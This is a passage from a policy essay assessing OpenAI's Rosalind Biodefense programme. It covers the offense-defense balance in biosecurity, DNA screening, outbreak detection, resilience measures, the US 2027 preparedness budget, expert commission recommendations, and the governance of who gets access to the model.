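| Early-warning network | 18 months | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| Hardest defences in the RAND plan | 48 months | 42 months | 30 months |

If AI doubles the threat in the earlier example, each year of exposure adds 5,000 expected deaths. Over 42 months of exposure, that would be 17,500, and shortening the exposure by a year would prevent 5,000 of those deaths.

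The slowest projects therefore seem to have the most to gain, but only if AI can speed up the slow parts. If trials, construction and official approval take 80% of the time and AI halves the rest, the whole project gets 10% shorter. For a project like that, starting a year earlier would help more than having a better model.

### Lone actors, groups and states

*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* argues that each combination of attacker, defender and goal has its own balance, and that improving one can make another worse. The essay cites Rosalind Biodefense as an example of defensive acceleration.

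AI may help lone actors most. In Righetti's scenario, it raises the share of biology PhDs who could make a virus from 20% to 40%, and the share of other science and engineering graduates who could do so from 1% to 11%. But lone actors are also the easiest to stop, because they depend on others for information and materials. RAND's analysts think that cutting these off may be enough to stop them. A model's refusal or a rejected DNA order could end an attempt.

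How much organised groups would gain from AI is harder to judge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained members, but when it released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, nobody is known to have fallen ill. CNAS (2024), a US security think tank, attributes the limited success of such groups to the complexity of building and using biological weapons. A group that has everything except expertise might gain more from AI than a lone actor who also lacks a laboratory. Fear of punishment may not deter an ideological group, so defenders have to catch the group or limit the damage.

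States probably gain the least from a language model in relative terms because they have their own specialists, but they are also the hardest to block. A state can make its own DNA, so screening by private companies does little to stop it. CNAS argues that states have held back because biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, and could easily harm the country that used them.

Better defences could occasionally make a state more likely to attack. In the essay's example, a country fortifies its borders so well that a neighbour no longer fears a disease spreading back to its own people, and so becomes more willing to release one. A government that had secretly vaccinated its own population might reason the same way. This is a fair objection to helping only one country's defenders, but a weaker one to defences that many countries share, because an attacker gains little if its target is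 also protected.

Good defences can also deter states. The RAND plan treats public-health preparedness as a form of deterrence, as Axios reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), and the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* builds a strategy on the idea. The threat of punishment deters attackers only if the victim can tell who attacked. In July the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense called for investment in AI-enabled forensics and attribution, along with surveillance, diagnostics and countermeasures, in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026).

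### Which defences gain most from early access

DNA screening probably gains the most. It is largely software, so defenders can look for gaps and repair them before attackers have the same model. In October 2025 a study in *Science* reported that screening tools didn't reliably catch some AI-designed proteins. The researchers then helped to repair part of that gap. *The Four Pillars* argues that defenders should have the long-run advantage here, because recognising a dangerous design should be easier for AI than creating one. That advantage disappears if a customer can order from a company that doesn't screen.

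Defenders could also use AI to detect outbreaks earlier. The system that Patel and colleagues describe would read 145 billion short pieces of genetic material a day from sewage at ten major airports, and another 16 million longer ones from volunteers' nasal swabs. No team of people could look through that much data, so better software would help a great deal. If infections doubled every three days, a warning a week earlier would come when about a fifth as many people were infected. A US programme that tests air travellers recently reported a new flu variant seven days before anyone else published a sequence, so a week is a realistic gain. But as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions, AI can't make up for places where nobody collects samples, and experts still have to check the alerts.

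For vaccines and drugs, the model helps mostly at the design stage, and defenders' lead in access will usually end before the trials do. Early access is more useful if defenders work on countermeasures that cover whole families of viruses and finish as much of the slow testing as they can before an outbreak.

Respirators and clean air may do the most to shift the balance towards defence, because they protect people whichever pathogen the attacker chooses. But GPT-Rosalind helps with them the least. A model could help engineers test a filter or plan how to distribute masks, but a country would build its stockpile about as quickly without it, because the main constraints are money and factory capacity.

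## Societal resilience and the limits of a company programme

OpenAI wants Rosalind Biodefense to increase societal resilience, a society's ability to prevent, detect, withstand and recover from a biological event, whatever its origin. A better research tool doesn't increase resilience by itself. Better software might let an architect design a hospital in half the time, but the town won't have more beds until someone pays for the building and hires the nurses.

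### Measuring resilience

Resilience sounds vague, but people can observe a good deal of it:

| Measure | What someone could record | What it depends on besides research |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Days from the first infection to the first alert | Clinics that take samples and laboratories that test them |
| Time to a countermeasure | Days from the alert until people at risk get a vaccine or drug | Trials, regulators, factories and delivery |
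| Hospital capacity | How many extra patients hospitals could treat within a week | Staff, beds and oxygen |
| Essential services | How long power, water and food supplies would last with a third of the staff absent | Protective equipment, spare staff and stocks |

Many health agencies already use a target called 7-1-7, under which health workers have seven days from the start of an outbreak to detect it, one day to notify the public-health authorities, and another seven days to complete the first steps of the response. Small outbreaks happen every year, so a country can check how often it meets the target without waiting for a pandemic.

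CEPI, one of OpenAI's partners, aims to have a vaccine within 100 days, and OpenAI could use that goal to measure progress on countermeasures. But a vaccine that exists on day 100 might not reach most people until day 400. It would be better to count the days until, say, half the people at greatest risk have received a dose.

The measures also affect one another. Suppose a city has 200 intensive care beds and 25 patients in them, and the number of patients doubles every week. The beds run out after three weeks. Doubling the beds to 400 adds one week. If masks and cleaner air slowed the spread so that patients doubled every two weeks, the original 200 beds would last six weeks.

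A model's scores on biology tests don't measure any of this. OpenAI seems to agree, as it wants measurements that "distinguish promising demonstrations from validated progress". Six months after the launch, it doesn't appear to have published a before-and-after figure for any of the four measures.

### Whether access is the bottleneck

A team that gets free access to GPT-Rosalind may still lack money, staff, samples or a factory. If one of those shortages is holding up its work, the model will speed up a step that wasn't causing the delay.

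DNA screening, where early access looks most useful, can have this problem too. Suppose Fourth Eon, the screening developer among the first partners, used GPT-Rosalind to build an excellent system. DNA companies would have to pay for it and accept delays to some orders, so a company that skipped screening could sell faster and more cheaply. Unless a law required every company to screen, the careless companies that most needed the system would have the least reason to buy it.

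The objection is strongest for hospital capacity and essential services, which depend mostly on what governments are willing to pay for. It is weaker for a small research group with a good idea and more data than it has time to read, because such a group may well lack the help a model provides.

### The 2027 budget request

In April 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut the budget of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) by 12.5% in fiscal 2027, which began in October. The cut would include $356 million from the department's preparedness office, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), or nearly 10% of that office's budget.

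ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* "recommends cuts to medical countermeasure programs", and its table shows large ones. The White House says the request supports medical countermeasures and maintains critical supplies in the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of drugs and equipment for emergencies. This description could give the impression that the request spares both from cuts.

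Congress has its own plans. NACCHO's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026), an analysis by the association of local health departments, compares the request with a bill that the House committee approved in June. These are the lines that matter most for biodefence, in millions of dollars:

| Programme | 2026 budget | White House request | House committee |
|---|---|---|---|
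| Developing countermeasures (BARDA) | 1,050 | 654 | 1,060 |
| Buying countermeasures (Project BioShield) | 850 | 725 | 880 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 1,000 | 938 | 1,060 |
| Hospital readiness | 307 | 30 | 70 |
| Emergency grants to state and local health departments | 735 | 350 | 750 |
| Sequencing germs to track outbreaks | 43 | 66 | 58 |

Some of the cuts in the request partly reflect money moving between offices. ASPR would move about $105 million of salaries and expenses from BARDA, its countermeasure development agency, to a new management office. It would also move the stockpile's salaries there, and says overall funding for the stockpile would stay in line with 2026 priorities.

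After allowing for the move, BARDA would still lose about $291 million, or 28%, leaving it with $759 million. ASPR expects it to aim for the same results as in 2026. If results are roughly proportional to spending, BARDA would have to achieve 38% more per dollar to match them (1,050 ÷ 759 ≈ 1.38). A good AI model might help, but a gain of that size across trials and manufacturing as well as research would be remarkable. OpenAI's free access could then offset part of a budget cut without adding to the country's defences.

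Hospitals would lose the most. The request ends the Hospital Preparedness Program, which gives out $240 million a year in grants to help hospitals prepare for emergencies. The U.S. Government argues that many hospitals struggled with Covid-19 surges despite this money, and that emergency grants from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and stronger state efforts could support the same work. But the request also cuts those CDC grants by more than half.

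The request would also end the Medical Reserve Corps, a network of more than 260,000 volunteers who help in emergencies. The corps costs $6.24 million a year, or about $24 per volunteer, so ending it seems unlikely to save much.

The White House does want to spend more in some areas. ASPR's line for "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" would grow from $10 million to $327 million, largely to store drug ingredients and make more medicines in the United States. That should help if an outbreak cuts off foreign supplies. The extra money for sequencing should help with detection, one of the areas where AI can help most.

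### What Congress has done

The House Appropriations Committee rejected most of the proposed cuts to countermeasures. Its bill, approved along party lines, would give ASPR $3.648 billion, about $44 million less than in 2026. The committee says the bill increases funding for developing and buying countermeasures by $105 million. The bill would also keep the Medical Reserve Corps, but the committee agreed with the White House on ending the main hospital grants.

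The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on 16 November, more than six weeks into the budget year. By then the government was running on a stopgap law that keeps spending at 2026 levels until 11 December (National Association of Counties, *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027.

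Congress has not enacted the cuts or ruled them out. The uncertainty itself does some harm, because a hospital can't sensibly hire an emergency planner with a grant that may disappear in a few months.

In July, federal health agencies estimated that preparing for pandemics and other health emergencies would take $53.5 billion over three years, compared with $20 billion if funding stayed flat. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that $33.2 billion of the larger figure would go to BARDA. Three months earlier, the White House had proposed cutting BARDA's funding.

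Agencies have a reason to ask for generous budgets, so $53.5 billion may be too high. Prashant Yadav, an expert on countermeasure supply at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the document lacks a cohesive action plan. Yadav argued that responsibility is spread across too many agencies for the government to set clear priorities, especially if Congress provides only part of the money. A language model can't settle that kind of disagreement, though it could help officials compare the options.

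### What two expert groups recommend

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel based at the Atlantic Council think tank, published *Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026. The Commission made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its Apollo Program for Biodefense. It had held a public meeting on the subject on 4 June, the day OpenAI published its action plan.

The Commission wants AI for detecting outbreaks and designing countermeasures, as well as tools that can trace a genetic sequence back to the AI system that designed it. It also wants secure facilities for testing frontier, open-weight and specialised biological models before release. It would extend DNA screening to laboratories that customers operate remotely and to benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a company.

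Some of this supports OpenAI's case. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says that defenders need secure access to the best AI systems, as well as good biological data and people trained in both AI and biodefence. It adds that federal agencies need access to commercial models to understand what they can do. In return, the government should give AI developers information about biological threats, which would help address the complaint that companies design access schemes without fully understanding the danger.

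The Commission's support is not very independent evidence for the programme, though, because the Commission cites OpenAI's launch announcements for the benefits of biology models and OpenAI's action plan when it calls for the government and industry to share information. It is also more alarmed about uplift than the evidence warrants. It cites trials in which AI helped people with modest scientific training write better plans for acquiring weapons, but doesn't mention the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI made no clear difference. It also doesn't say how much its recommendations would cost or which agency should carry them out.

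Harvard's Belfer Center published a much longer report, *Deterrence by Resilience*, in August. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who was President Biden's homeland security adviser, led the project. The report makes recommendations on general-purpose AI models, biological data, specialised AI tools, DNA screening and the regulation of laboratories. It also covers outbreak detection, tracing attacks to their source, emergency response, supply chains and international cooperation.

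About half of the main text is on detection, response and resilience, and about an eighth is on the risks of general-purpose models. The chapter on detection assesses how existing monitoring systems performed during Covid-19, then considers how to build, pay for and govern one that is always ready. This breadth fits the view that a model is only one part of biodefence. An appendix examines whether AI developers should be liable for biological harm. Liability would give them a financial reason to be careful about whom they approve.

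Shankar Sundaram, a contributing author to the Belfer Center's report and a member of its core advisory group, wrote about building a "national data foundry", presumably a shared source of biological data for researchers and AI developers. Sundaram's Bioresilience Incubator at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is working with OpenAI, which quotes Sundaram in its launch post.

Sundaram's two roles don't amount to two independent endorsements of giving AI to defenders. The overlap isn't improper, because biodefence is a small field and a report without people who work in it would probably be worse.

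### Rules on DNA synthesis and frontier models

In mid-2026 US law still didn't require DNA companies to screen their orders, though many do so voluntarily. In 2024 the White House science office adopted a framework under which researchers with federal funding would buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump directed the office, in Executive Order 14292, to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed without a new version. OpenAI takes its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research from the same order.

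A framework tied to federal funding also leaves a gap, because an attacker can pay with private money. On 3 June, five days after Rosalind Biodefense launched, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others signed an open letter, cited by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, supporting mandatory screening and record-keeping. Such a law could do more for safety than a new screening tool, since it would cover the companies that don't screen at all. It would also cost OpenAI very little, because the duties would fall on DNA makers.

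Screening rules would have to keep changing as AI gets better at redesigning dangerous proteins. A law that set a fixed list of dangerous sequences could be out of date within a year. Requiring companies to pass regular tests with new examples would make more sense.

Federal rules on AI models are even more limited. In July the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wrote that no mandatory federal framework required developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model. OpenAI says it has worked closely with the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and with its British counterpart, but that cooperation is voluntary. California requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but does not require an official to approve each model.

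The White House can still intervene case by case, as it did in June over models with strong hacking abilities. But companies can't plan around such interventions, and the public can't check whether officials apply them consistently, as they could with a standing rule on biology.

### Who decides who counts as a defender

A US laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria has to register with the federal government, and the FBI checks each person who will have access to them. People who fail the check can ask for a review. OpenAI sets the rules for access to GPT-Rosalind and also decides who gets it.

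The objection to this arrangement is partly about legitimacy, because OpenAI has to decide whom to trust and the people who would suffer from a bad decision can't vote it out. Who counts as a defender can be a political question, especially when the applicant is a foreign government. For example, a public-health agency in an authoritarian country might do excellent work on flu and also answer to the army.

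OpenAI also has a conflict of interest. It has invested in the biodefence start-ups Red Queen Bio and Valthos, and their competitors may have to ask OpenAI for access to its best biology model. Nobody has shown that OpenAI favours companies it has invested in. But public agencies normally have rules to keep officials out of this position, and OpenAI could adopt similar ones.

OpenAI's defenders could fairly answer that someone has to choose who gets access, and that no public body currently does this for AI models. A company that refused to choose would have to give the model to everyone or to no one. A government would not necessarily choose better. Officials might exclude foreign scientists for reasons unrelated to biosecurity, or take a year to approve a laboratory that needs help urgently.

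One compromise would be an independent panel that sets the criteria and hears appeals, while OpenAI keeps the power to suspend a dangerous user immediately. This would make the scheme fairer without slowing the response to a threat. The panel would need biosecurity experts without financial ties to the AI companies, and there may not be many.

The other part of the objection is that competition tends to weaken voluntary restraint. As rivals relax their restrictions, a company that refuses biology questions loses more customers to them, and if those rivals also answer attackers, its refusals do less for safety.

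Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

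Those are sensible conditions, and publishing them is better than loosening the rules quietly. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If several companies each stayed slightly stricter than the most careless one, they could all end up much less strict than they started. A law that applied to every developer would remove most of the pressure to loosen rules within the country that passed it, but it would not remove the pressure from foreign models or from open-weight models people have already downloaded.

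### The shortage of direct critics

Very little of this criticism is specifically about Rosalind Biodefense. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* mentions the programme only as an example in a broader argument that better defences can sometimes backfire. The IAPS team was criticising access schemes in cybersecurity when it wrote that companies lacked a strategy for turning access into protection. Tom Inglesby objected to the lack of mandatory government review after Anthropic published its misuse cases. The researchers who think defensive technology can't keep up with AI are worried about much more than biology.

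Several of their arguments still apply to OpenAI's programme, but it would be misleading to say that biosecurity experts collectively oppose it. Their silence may be partly due to the programme's small size and lack of results. Some experts also work for organisations that have access to the model or would like it, which gives them a reason to hold back criticism.

The lack of critics is therefore only weak evidence that the programme is a good idea. The general objections are more useful, because people can check them against what OpenAI does.

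### OpenAI's reply and the case for acting first

OpenAI accepts much of the argument about bottlenecks. It writes in its action plan that it "does not view biodefense as a technology problem alone". It sees its role as providing useful tools, evidence and support, and asks governments to supply most of the rest.

This is a good answer to the objection that OpenAI is offering a model as a substitute for a health service. It is less satisfying as a plan, because the US government has spent much of 2026 discussing how much to cut from the other defences it relies on.

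There is still a reasonable case for acting before governments do. If OpenAI had waited for Congress to settle the 2027 budget, nobody in the programme would have the model yet, and a lead that may last only about six months would already have run out. Some partners can also make progress without new federal money. A screening company can improve its software, and CEPI gets funding from many countries. If money arrives later, teams that already know what the model is good for will probably spend it better.

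Acting first also produces evidence. A health agency that runs an outbreak exercise with GPT-Rosalind might find that the model writes a decent plan in an hour but nobody has the authority to carry it out. That would be worth knowing before an emergency, even if it made the model look less important.

Politicians may treat free AI as a reason to spend less on public health. That can't explain the 2027 budget request, which the White House published nearly two months before the programme launched. But it could become a problem in later years, particularly if companies exaggerate what their models can do. OpenAI could reduce this risk by stating in each announcement of a success how much public money and staff time it required.

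The harder problem is that the risk comes before the benefit. OpenAI takes on the risk of misuse as soon as it approves a user, but society benefits only when someone delivers a working defence. If the money for trials or equipment never comes, OpenAI will have taken that risk for very little benefit.

OpenAI can reduce this problem by being selective about projects as well as people. It already prefers partners who can test the model's output and connect it to real operations. It could also ask each applicant who will pay for the finished tool, who will run it, and which measure of resilience it should improve. A team with a health agency ready to use its work may deserve access ahead of one with a better idea but no way to deliver it.
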